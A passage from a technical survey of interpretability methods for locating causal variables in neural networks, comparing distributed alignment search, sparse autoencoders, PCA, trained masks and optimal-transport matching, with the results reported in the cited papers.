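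| The same, plus: is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two models with boundary checks fit far better. In runs that found a match, each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the vector's 4,096 entries. A rotation trained on one price range scored 0.95 on another. The match for both checks fell by only a few points when the researchers put irrelevant sentences before the prompt or changed the requested answers to "True" and "False".

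The low scores for the other two models are harder to interpret. The tested sites started at the first digit of the amount, which comes after the range in the prompt. If Alpaca stores the range at the earlier tokens and retrieves it from there, swaps at the tested sites would miss it.

Boundless DAS is still used for its original purpose of avoiding a manual search over $k$, as in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026). But learning $k$ doesn't help if the site or the hypothesis is wrong. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used it to look for the carry in Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, as the model wrote out additions step by step. Probes could read the carry from the activations, but on 64 new pairs, swapping the learned coordinates gave the predicted answer once in the version trained only on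 example responses and eight times in the final version. Dalton lists several possible reasons that the result doesn't distinguish between, including a non-linear encoding, the wrong site, poor optimisation and a model that doesn't add with carries in the assumed form.

The rotation for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, and training used 20,000 examples, so reviewers asked whether a high IIA meant much. When Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one, the score for both boundary checks at one of the best sites fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The learned subspace therefore has something a random one lacks, but a flexible search might also find structure that is there by chance, a risk Wu and colleagues expected to grow with model size. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) addresses this risk by counting only the margin by which a learned subspace beats random ones and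 other simple swaps, and by testing whether the subspace also works on types of input it was not trained on.

### Learning where to swap

Wu and colleagues say their method replaces the remaining brute-force steps of DAS, but they still trained it separately at seven layers and at each token position. Treating several positions as one long vector requires a very large matrix, because the number of entries grows with the square of the vector's length. Ten positions in Alpaca would need about 1.6 billion entries.

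*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second network, or hypernetwork, to choose the token positions. The hypernetwork takes as input a description in words, such as "the country of a city", and can also read the hidden vectors of the model under study on the base and the source. For each base token, it divides a weight of 1 between the source's tokens and the option of leaving the base token alone. If the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", it ideally pairs the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris", and swapping the right subspace there makes the model answer "France".

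The hypernetwork also adjusts the subspace to the description. It outputs a vector $v$ and reflects a shared 128-dimensional subspace with

$$H = I - \frac{2\,v v^{\top}}{v^{\top} v}$$

A reflection keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so the result is still a valid subspace for DAS. It also leaves every direction perpendicular to $v$ unchanged, so the reflected subspace shares at least 127 of its 128 dimensions with the original, and the subspaces for any two descriptions share at least 126. Reflecting a subspace is therefore much less flexible than training a new one for each concept, and most of the flexibility HyperDAS adds comes from choosing the tokens. The layer and the subspace dimension of 128 are still set by hand, whereas Boundless DAS learns the dimension $k$.

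Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS in Llama3-8B on RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates and three other kinds of entity. The score rewards changing the target attribute and leaving the others unchanged. They compared HyperDAS with MDAS, which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* describes as DAS with attribute isolation added to its training objective. MDAS always swaps at the entity's last token. HyperDAS averaged 84.7 and MDAS 76.0, but HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation per training pass. For laureates and occupations, HyperDAS was no better than MDAS at changing the target attribute, and scored higher because it changed the other attributes less.

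A hypernetwork that receives both inputs can also score well without finding the concept. Suppose the description specifies a city's latitude and the base prompt is about the city's country. The correct swap leaves the answer unchanged, so the hypernetwork learned to produce the right answer by making no swap whenever the two attributes differed. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the base prompt that names the attribute.

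Partial swaps also allowed misleadingly high scores. Without a penalty for pairing one source token with many base tokens, training spread the swap over most of the sentence, and when the penalty was too strong, it blended many hidden vectors into one. Both versions scored about 94 with partial swaps but failed once each token could have only one partner. The researchers therefore used a moderate penalty and tested with one-to-one pairs.

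Even then, the preferred version of HyperDAS usually read a city's attribute from the last token of its name and wrote it into the second-to-last. If a concept has one location, reading and writing should use the same place. Sun and colleagues also trained a version that treats the base and the source alike. Its average fell to 76.9, barely above MDAS. Most of the drop came from verbs, and this version did slightly better than the preferred one on cities, so the gain from learned positions doesn't always depend on reading in one place and writing in another.

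## How is a feature space learned without the hypothesised algorithm?

Unlike DAS, principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need only a large collection of hidden vectors, which a researcher can record by running the network on ordinary text. Both methods fit coordinates to patterns in how those vectors vary. Neither method tests whether the network's later layers use those coordinates.

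### Directions of greatest variance

PCA finds the unit vector $w_1$ along which the hidden vectors are most spread out:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \mathrm{Var}(w^{\top}h)$$

PCA then finds the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to $w_1$, and continues until it has $d$ directions. If the experimenter keeps all of them, PCA is a rotation like the one in DAS and is exactly invertible. But it chooses the rotation by a different criterion, which can give the wrong axes.

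Take the two-neuron network again, with $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = a - b$, and suppose that $a$ and $b$ agree on 60% of the inputs. Then $h_1$ has a variance of 2.4, $h_2$ has a variance of 1.6, and the two are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the neurons themselves, which can't isolate $a$. A mild correlation in the data is therefore enough to give the wrong axes, even though the later layers use $a$ and $b$ separately. (If the two are independent, every direction has a variance of 2 and PCA has no reason to prefer any of them.)

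Variance is also a poor guide to how much a variable matters. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that classifies each input in two independent ways, by an easy linear rule and by a hard, highly non-linear one. The network got both classifications right on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard answer about 5%, although the output layer computes both from that layer with the same kind of linear step. The first several principal components showed clear clusters for the easy answer but little trace of the hard one.

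Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since training on the hard rule first narrowed it. Another part arises because a network can compute a non-linear rule in several ways, which spreads the rule's variance over more dimensions. An experimenter who keeps only the top few components may therefore discard a variable that decides one of the network's two outputs.

### Sparse autoencoders

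An SAE can have many more features than the hidden vector has entries. The reason for using more is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. If that is right, a rotation has too few axes to give every concept its own coordinate. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B's vectors of 2,304 entries, with 80 to 320 features active at once.

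In the standard design, an encoder computes the features $f$ and a decoder turns them back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the hidden vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + c_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + c_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction in the space of hidden vectors, so apart from the offset $c_d$, $\hat h$ is a sum of these columns, each weighted by how active its feature is. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise

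$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\Big]$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, and the sum is the sparsity penalty. With 73,728 columns, there are many ways to write the same vector, and the penalty favours those with low total activity, which in practice means few active features.

The penalty also makes the active features too small. If one column of length 1 fits a vector perfectly at size $x$, the loss is lowest at $x - \lambda/2$. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured the effect in a small artificial network by keeping the SAE's choice of active features and refitting only their sizes. The sizes rose by 22.5% on average and the squared error fell by 91%. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active features for each vector.

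The reconstruction loss has a bias like PCA's. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that a squared error rewards an SAE mainly for reconstructing whatever carries the most variance. Rare features carry little variance. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions active on about 1 vector in 16 and others on about 1 in 300,000. They gave each SAE the correct sparsity and number of features. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active.

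When every direction was equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A similar SAE that limits activity across a batch of vectors, instead of for each vector, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. So an SAE can find the true directions, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that it has found them.

### Swapping features that don't convert back exactly

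Write $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ for the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Let $f_b$ be the base's features and $f'$ the same list after the swap. If the network continues from $W_d f' + c_d$ alone, its output may change even when the experimenter swaps nothing, because the base's $\varepsilon_b$ has disappeared. The usual remedy is to add it back:

$$h' = W_d f' + c_d + \varepsilon_b = h_b + W_d(f' - f_b)$$

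With the base's reconstruction error $\varepsilon_b$ added back, swapping no features returns exactly $h_b$, so any change in the output comes from the swapped features. But swapping every feature gives $\hat h_s + \varepsilon_b$ instead of $h_s$, because the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct still comes from the base. If the variable lies partly in $\varepsilon$, no set of features can transfer all of it. A low score could then mean either that the features are bad or that the SAE didn't fully capture the variable.

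*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used another remedy when removing single features. It compared the reconstruction without the feature to the full reconstruction, so the same reconstruction error affected both runs. This isolates the feature's effect, but in a network running on reconstructed vectors.

An early experiment shows how much damage reconstruction can do. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, chose 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew. They swapped features at the city's token, for 3,200 pairs in all. Copying the country from Tokyo to Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. For each feature space they trained a mask to select the features, and averaged the accuracy on the attribute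 that should change and the one that shouldn't. These are their percentages for country swaps at layer 1:

| Feature space | Country correct | Continent correct | Average | Knowledge left after reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE (standard) | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve the output | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
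| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve later layers too | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |

Leaving the vector unchanged would score at least 50, because the continent would always be right. The Bloom SAE scored lower, probably because its reconstructions alone removed nearly half the model's knowledge of these cities. The OpenAI SAE's reconstructions preserved nearly all of that knowledge, so they don't explain why swapping its country features left the continent wrong about half the time, as swapping neurons did. DAS shows that a linear subspace at that site does separate country from continent. The last row is hard to interpret, because a model that has lost 99% of its knowledge should not name the correct country 86% of the time.

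These SAEs and this model are old, and the test covers one pair of attributes. At layer 5 the pattern was similar, with averages of 70 for the OpenAI SAE, 73 for neurons and 94 for DAS.

### A label is a proposed correspondence

PCA and SAEs produce a numbered list of features that aren't matched to any variables. To test an algorithm, a researcher still needs a correspondence between its variables and the features. One way to get it is to train a mask on the algorithm's predictions, as Chaudhary and Geiger did. Another is to label each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

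Researchers now usually automate the labelling with two language models. One reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description, and the other uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. Korznikov and colleagues found that these predictions were right about 90% of the time for fully trained SAEs. Labelling a feature "mentions of France" amounts to the hypothesis that it carries one value of the variable "country". But this accuracy only measures how well the label predicts the feature's activity. The test doesn't involve changing the feature, so the label has the same weakness as a probe.

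Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the labels for the SAE features scored about as well as those for trained transformers. A transformer with random weights has learned no algorithm, so a label's high score can't be evidence that the network uses the feature in a learned algorithm.

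A single label is also unlikely to cover a whole variable. When Hoang and colleagues used a mask to select the features for a city's country in Gemma-2-2B, the mask selected 2,828, 3,654 or 12,900 of about 65,000 features, depending on the type of SAE. A plausible reason is that the variable has many values and each feature responds to only a few of them. Removing the same feature in different contexts also rarely changed the output in a consistent direction.

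In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature that responds to only one concept can change that concept alone. They generated 382,459 sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and trained several types of SAE on vectors from Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Most features responded to only one concept, but predicting a concept well generally took about ten features.

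They then picked the feature that correlated best with each value of each concept, such as positive sentiment, and set it to five times its highest activation. They added the reconstruction error back and used probes on the final layer to measure how much every concept had changed. Their selectivity score divides the intended change by the sum of the changes to all other concepts. For the three types of SAE in their main comparison, the mean score was between 0.25 and 0.84, so the side effects together typically outweighed the intended effect. The four concepts have eleven values in all, eight of them outside sentiment, so a selectivity of 0.25 for a sentiment feature means that the average side effect is about half the intended change.

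Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects did not come from features interfering with one another. This test is harsher than an interchange intervention because it used five times the highest activation, which is outside the range of real inputs, and changed only one of the about ten features that the concept occupied. Copying the whole group's values from a real source input might have been more selective. The researchers recommend supervised methods for concepts known in advance, because their probes tracked the concepts better than the SAEs did, except when two concepts almost always occurred together.

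### A matching direction may never be active

When an artificial network's true directions are known, the usual way to check whether an SAE recovered them is to look for a decoder column that points nearly the same way. Bal tested whether this kind of recovery implies a causal effect. The network stored 22 known features in eight dimensions, and a feature counted as recovered if some column had a cosine of at least 0.90 with its direction, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented each feature alone, checked whether the matching SAE feature was active, and set that SAE feature to zero to see whether the output changed.

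A well-trained SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching SAE features were never active. A deliberately degraded SAE recovered 18, and three of the matching SAE features were never active. The abstract's figure of 77% for a degraded SAE comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 best matches were inactive. Most of those 17 were below the 0.90 threshold for recovery, so 77% is not the share of recovered features that had inactive matches.

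All five failures occurred because the network had stored two features in opposite directions, $v$ and $-v$, and the SAE had learned one column for both. Because the encoder sets negative values to zero, the SAE feature is active for one of them and inactive for the other. The signed cosine would be close to −1 for the one it misses, which would then not have counted as recovered. The audit is therefore better evidence against ignoring the cosine's sign than against SAEs.

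A direction can work for steering and still be useless for an interchange intervention. For the silent member, the SAE feature is zero on both the base and the source, so copying its value from the source to the base changes nothing. But when Bal forced the same feature to a negative value, the network's output for that member rose sharply.

Bal also used 83 hand-written concepts to examine a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those was never active. Seven is too few to estimate a rate.

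### How well do random features do?

A mask that chooses among tens of thousands of features might succeed even if the features themselves are poor. To measure this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at random values. They then swapped attributes of cities in Gemma-2-2B, with a mask trained to select the features, and averaged the success at changing the target attribute and at preserving the others. The variance figures below are for one type of SAE (JumpReLU) and the swap scores for another (BatchTopK):

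| What training could change | Variance explained | Swap score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Everything, but each decoder column had to stay near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| The encoder only | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| The decoder and activation thresholds only | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The paper's abstract reports that its baselines match fully trained SAEs, at 0.73 against 0.72 for swaps. This result rests mainly on the version whose columns had to stay near their random start. Each column only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction $v_0$, so it could become $0.8\,v_0 + 0.6\,u$ for any perpendicular direction $u$. Its cosine with $u$ would then be 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The constraint therefore still left room for substantial learning.

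The fully random decoder is a cleaner comparison, and it does clearly worse than a trained SAE. But a swap that changes nothing scores about 0.5, so random directions still achieve roughly a third to a half of the trained SAE's improvement over that baseline. Because these directions aren't learned, their improvement has to come from the trained encoder and the fitted mask, which here is the correspondence.

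Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on such tests mean little in any case. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used SAE test suite, and found that two of them should not be used and that the others vary considerably when remeasured with a new random seed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say that an SAE that clearly beat the random versions would be better evidence of real features.

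### Variables nobody hypothesised

SAEs can suggest variables that no one has thought of, which DAS can't do. Hoang and colleagues mention a feature in Gemma-2-9B that is active on the token after a punctuation mark. Few people writing a causal model by hand would include such a variable. Mueller and colleagues, who built the MIB benchmark, warn that a language model's concepts may not be the ones a person would use for the same task. If so, when a carry variable fits badly, the SAE features active during additions might at least give a researcher a starting point.

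Training an SAE doesn't involve a hypothesis, so the same SAE can be used for many questions, and its directions can't have been fitted to the algorithm under test. The mask can still overfit, but only by selecting from a fixed list of features.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that some SAE features matter to the network. Cho, Wu and colleagues took features that respond to a single word or other token and set them to zero in seven combinations of model and SAE, across 208 layers in total. In 178 of those layers, this significantly lowered the score that the model gave to that token as its output. How much a feature mattered depended on its SAE family, even on the same model. With one family, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98% of the time, which suggests that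 other parts of the vector made up for the loss.

All these causal tests used concepts the researchers chose in advance, such as countries, sentiment and single tokens. Researchers can also use supervised methods for such concepts, and one of these, DAS, did far better in the one direct comparison here, on GPT-2 small. A test of discovery would start from an unexpected SAE feature, add it to a causal model as a new variable, and check the causal model's predictions with interchange interventions on new inputs.

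## How is a correspondence found when the features are held fixed?

With the features held fixed, a researcher still has to choose a site and a set of features there. Both choices come from finite lists, so one could try every candidate and keep the one with the highest IIA. This is practical for sites, but as the number of features grows, there are soon too many possible sets to try.

### Trying every candidate

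A 26-layer transformer reading a 40-token prompt has 1,040 residual-stream sites. Testing a whole-vector swap at each site on 200 pairs takes 208,000 runs of the network, which is feasible for a small language model. Mueller and colleagues tested fewer sites by trying every layer but only a few hand-picked token positions. The number of sites grows in proportion to the number of layers and the length of the prompt, and two variables need only twice as many tests as one.

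The number of possible sets of neurons grows much faster. A layer of 16 neurons has 65,536 subsets. If two variables need separate sets, each neuron can go to the first variable, the second or neither, which gives $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, assignments. For the 768 neurons in one of BERT's vectors, there are about $10^{366}$ assignments.

The brute-force search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* therefore tried only windows of neighbouring neurons. If each window has four neurons, a layer of 16 offers just 90 ways to give two variables windows that don't overlap. But the order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a variable's neurons to be neighbours. This is probably why the search missed the better set of neurons in the network that compares pairs of objects. (The paper's nine brute-force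 scores for BERT are identical to those for this small network, which looks like a copying error, so they say little about BERT.)

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out the consequence: researchers who test the wrong candidates may miss structure that is there.

### Training a mask

Desiderata-based masking (DBM) replaces the search over sets with gradient descent. Each feature gets a trainable number $m_i$, and during training the swap copies only a share of that feature from the source. With $F$ as the featurizer, as before, the blended features are

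$$f_i = \big(1-\sigma(m_i/T)\big)\,F(h_b)_i + \sigma(m_i/T)\,F(h_s)_i, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The network continues from the converted vector $F^{-1}(f)$. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in DAS, with the algorithm's answer after the swap as the label:

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b),\; \mathcal{N}_{f}(b)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_f(b)$ is the network's output on the base when it continues from the blended features. Only the numbers $m_i$ change during training.

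*Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) lists in advance what a swap should do, and trains a mask to satisfy these desiderata. For the country of a city, the two desiderata are that a question about the country should get the source's answer and a question about the continent should keep the base's. Chaudhary and Geiger call the same method "differential binary masking" and use the same abbreviation.

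The temperature $T$ controls how sharp the mask is. With $m_i = 0.5$, the feature takes 62% of its value from the source at $T = 1$ and 99% at $T = 0.1$. Mueller and colleagues lower $T$ from 1 to 0.01 during training, for the same reason that Boundless DAS sharpens its boundary gradually. For evaluation, the share each feature takes from the source becomes exactly 0 or 1. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) does this by rounding.

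Rounding a mask can undo what training achieved, so a mask's score means little until after rounding. One example is the two-neuron network with $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = a - b$, the base $(1,1)$ and the source $(-1,-1)$. The second neuron is 0 on both inputs, so only the share $t$ of the first neuron taken from the source matters. After the blend, later layers recover $1 - 2t$ for both $a$ and $b$, and the score for "equal" is their product, $(1-2t)^2$. Swapping $a$ alone should give "unequal", which needs a negative score, but $(1-2t)^2$ is never negative. The loss is 1.31 at $t = 0$ and at $t = 1$, but only 0.69 at $t = 0.5$, where the network gives both answers equal probability. Training at a fixed temperature therefore favours an even blend, and rounding it in either direction brings the loss back to 1.31.

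Nothing in the basic loss favours a small mask. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* selects from the singular vectors of a model's activations, which are directions much like principal components, and adds a penalty for size:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{the algorithm's answer}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

In this version $m_i$ is itself the share, between 0 and 1. A logit is the network's raw score for an answer, before the network turns scores into probabilities. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller mask. One weakness of this loss is that, unlike cross-entropy, it falls when the scores of all answers rise equally, even though the network's answer stays the same.

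Chaudhary and Geiger trained without a penalty. At layer 1 of GPT-2 small, their mask for a city's country swapped 89% of the neurons. That is close to copying the whole vector, which fits how often these swaps got the continent wrong. The counts are even harder to interpret for SAEs. A feature that is zero on both the base and the source has no effect on the loss, so training never changes its entry in the mask. About 98% of the OpenAI SAE's features were inactive in this test.

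A mask can also select coordinates after a learned rotation. When Chaudhary and Geiger use DAS, they train the mask and the rotation together, so the mask determines how many rotated coordinates to swap. Geiger and colleagues accordingly include both masking and DAS in one theory of causal abstraction.

### Optimal transport in a small case

DBM and DAS need a separate training run at every site that might hold the variable. PLOT, the method of Chang and colleagues, instead matches variables to sites whose swaps have similar effects. It does this using optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one distribution of weight onto another.

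Suppose we want to place two variables of the addition algorithm, the carry and the last digit, among three sites A, B and C. We summarise each swap by two numbers: how much it changes the leading part of the answer and how much it changes the last digit, on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping the carry in the algorithm gives $(1, 0)$, and swapping the last digit gives $(0, 1)$. Suppose the sites in the network give $(0.9, 0.1)$ for A, $(0.2, 0.8)$ for B and $(0, 0)$ for C, which has no effect at all. The cost of matching a variable to a site is the squared distance between their effects:

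$$c = \begin{pmatrix} 0.02 & 1.28 & 1.00 \\ 1.62 & 0.08 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the carry and the last digit, and the columns are A, B and C. Each variable starts with half a unit of weight, and each site must receive a third of a unit. The cheapest plan is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 0 & 1/6 \\ 0 & 1/3 & 1/6 \end{pmatrix}$$

This table is the coupling. The carry fills A and the last digit fills B. Each variable then has a sixth of a unit of weight left over, which can only go to C, so C receives a third of all the weight even though swapping it does nothing.

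One-sided unbalanced transport removes this defect. Each row must still sum to a half, because every variable has to go somewhere, but a site can receive more or less than a third at a price. The full problem is to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P \,\|\, \mu\nu^{\top}\big) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\top}\mathbf{1} \,\|\, \nu\big)$$

where $\mu$ lists the variables' weights, $\nu$ lists the sites' default weights, $P^{\top}\mathbf{1}$ is what each site actually receives, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. The balanced version drops the last term and requires every site to receive exactly its default.

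The term with $\varepsilon$ spreads the weight out. It makes the best coupling unique and allows a fast algorithm, Sinkhorn's, which in the balanced case starts from the numbers $e^{-c_{ij}/\varepsilon}$ and alternately rescales the rows and the columns until both have the right sums. For the small example, the different versions give:

| Version | Carry to A, B, C | Last digit to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
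| Balanced, $\varepsilon = 0$ | 0.33, 0, 0.17 | 0, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Balanced, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.27, 0.07, 0.16 | 0.06, 0.26, 0.18 |
| One-sided, $\varepsilon = 0$, $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0, 0.48, 0.02 |

The defect gets worse when there are many more sites than variables. When two variables are matched to the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, balanced transport gives each layer 1/26 of the weight. Each variable has to place half the weight, so it must spread over at least 13 layers and can't single out the best one. Chang and colleagues saw this kind of failure in all five of their runs. For the position of the correct answer, balanced transport selected layer 6, where swapping the whole vector never gave the predicted output. One-sided transport selected layer 17 or 19, where the same swap worked on 69 to 78% of pairs.

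### From effects to an intervention

The complete method has four steps and uses three separate sets of base and source pairs:

1. On the first set, swap each variable in the algorithm and each candidate site in the network, and record how the output changes.
2. Pool these changes into one list of numbers for each variable and each site, called its signature, and fit a coupling between the two groups of signatures.
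3. For each variable, keep the $K$ sites with the most weight. Choose $K$ and a strength $\lambda$ by IIA on the second set.
4. Measure IIA on the third set.

A candidate site may be a single neuron, a block of neurons, a group of principal components or a whole layer.

The changes pooled in step 2 can cancel. Setting a carry of 0 to 1 raises the answer and setting a carry of 1 to 0 lowers it, so an average over both kinds of pair may be close to zero. For the task of comparing objects, Chang and colleagues avoid this by listing the change on every pair. For binary addition, they average within groups of similar pairs, including eight groups that each flip one particular input bit. Over all 256 possible sums, the carry's effects in each of those eight groups would cancel exactly. The averages remain informative only because the first set contains half of the sums, which leaves a chance imbalance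 that affects the variables and the sites alike.

The intervention in step 3 is a weighted swap. Write $w_j$ for the weights of the selected sites, rescaled to sum to 1, and $W_j$ for the matrix whose columns are the directions that make up site $j$. If the sites lie in one layer, then

$$h' = h_b + \lambda \sum_{j} w_j\, W_j W_j^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

If they lie in several layers, the network applies the changes in order, each to a vector that the earlier changes have already affected.

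An intervention moves each coordinate in site $j$ by $\lambda w_j$ times the difference between its source and base values. With one site and $\lambda = 1$, this is an ordinary interchange intervention. With five equally weighted sites, an ordinary swap needs $\lambda = 5$. If $\lambda w_j$ is not 1, the coordinate stops short of its source value or overshoots it. For example, if a coordinate is 2 on the base and 5 on the source, $\lambda w_j = 2$ sets it to 8, which the network may never produce on a real input. The search for the language model allowed $\lambda$ up to 30 with at most five sites, and at $\lambda = 30$ at least one site would move at least six times as far as in a swap. Interchange interventions copy values from real inputs and were meant to rule out such unrealistic values, so a high IIA from an intervention that overshoots is weaker evidence that the network normally uses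 those coordinates in the way the algorithm predicts.

### From layers to coordinates

Matching every small block in every layer at once requires measuring thousands of signatures, so progressive localisation matches in stages. For the language model, the first stage treats each of the 26 layers as one site at the last token. For each variable, the researchers take the six layers with the most weight, test a whole-vector swap at each on the second set of pairs, and keep the best layer. The next stage divides that layer into blocks of neurons or groups of principal components and fits a new coupling to them.

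The first stage can discard the right layer. A whole-vector swap copies everything in the layer, so it works badly when the layer also stores something that should stay unchanged. In the two-neuron network, for example, the swap left the answer at "equal" even though the layer stores $a$. Searching from coarse to fine therefore assumes that the variable dominates what its layer passes on, or at least dominates more there than in other layers.

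### Comparing objects and adding binary numbers

Chang and colleagues first tested PLOT on deciding whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and matched the two relations to all 48 neurons in a single stage. They tested separately on pairs where the variable changes and on pairs where it doesn't. Averaged over both kinds and ten networks, PLOT reached an IIA of 0.993 and DAS reached 0.997. PLOT took 3.9 seconds and DAS took 184.

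This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that no tested set of neurons matched both relations above 0.73. But the two experiments used different trained networks, and PLOT swapped one relation at a time, could combine neurons from different layers, and could adjust the strength. In one run it used six neurons at strength 6 for one relation and five at strength 5 for the other. On average, each neuron then moved exactly as far as in an ordinary swap, so at least in that run the success probably doesn't come from exaggerated changes. The experiment doesn't show which of the other differences explain the discrepancy.

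The second task is adding two 4-bit binary numbers. A small recurrent network reads one pair of bits at a time, from the right, and updates a hidden vector of 16 numbers after each. It gets all 256 sums right. The variables are the three internal carries, and the natural place for each is the hidden vector at the time step that produces it. But the network also reads that step's digit of the answer from the same vector, so swapping the whole vector can copy a digit along with the carry. The table gives averages over five runs:

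| Method | IIA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PLOT on neurons, all time steps at once | 0.767 | 24.6 |
| PLOT on neurons, time step first | 0.792 | 20.1 |
| PLOT on principal components, all time steps at once | 0.900 | 24.7 |
| PLOT on principal components, time step first | 0.936 | 20.4 |
| DAS at the time step PLOT chose | 0.991 | 15.2 |
| DAS at every time step | 0.991 | 54.7 |

The choice of features mattered more than the choice between one stage and two. In one run, the two-stage version needed 8, 16 and 8 neurons for the three carries, but only 1, 2 and 1 principal components. PCA fits the principal components to the network's hidden vectors before the matching, which then holds them fixed, so the improvement comes from learning a feature space without using the algorithm. DAS, which uses the algorithm to learn the space, closed most of the remaining gap.

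### Multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B

The third task comes from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. A prompt states that a banana is yellow, asks for its colour, and lists four colours under four letters. The algorithm first finds the position of the right colour, then returns the letter at that position. Suppose the base lists yellow third, under C, and the source lists it second, with the letters H, T, P and X. Swapping in the source's position should produce B, the base's second letter, while swapping in the source's answer letter should produce T.

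Chang and colleagues generated 10,000 questions because the public dataset was small, and used 200 pairs to fit the methods. They also scored the model's single most likely token, which is stricter than the benchmark's practice of accepting a longer output that contains the right letter. No direct PLOT intervention could use more than 1,152 dimensions, half the width of the vector. These are their averages over five runs:

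| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT on neurons, all layers at once | 0.429 | 0.762 | 0.596 | 113 |
| PLOT on neurons, layer first | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 49 |
| PLOT on principal components, all layers at once | 0.764 | 0.912 | 0.838 | 125 |
| PLOT on principal components, layer first | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |
| DBM on neurons | 0.788 | 0.661 | 0.725 | 14 |
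| DBM on principal components | 0.770 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 15 |
| DBM on SAE features | 0.713 | 0.799 | 0.756 | 15 |
| DAS at the layer PLOT chose | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |
| DAS at every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |

On average, the best direct PLOT intervention came within 3.5 percentage points of full DAS, but it was about 16 points worse on the position and 9 points better on the letter.

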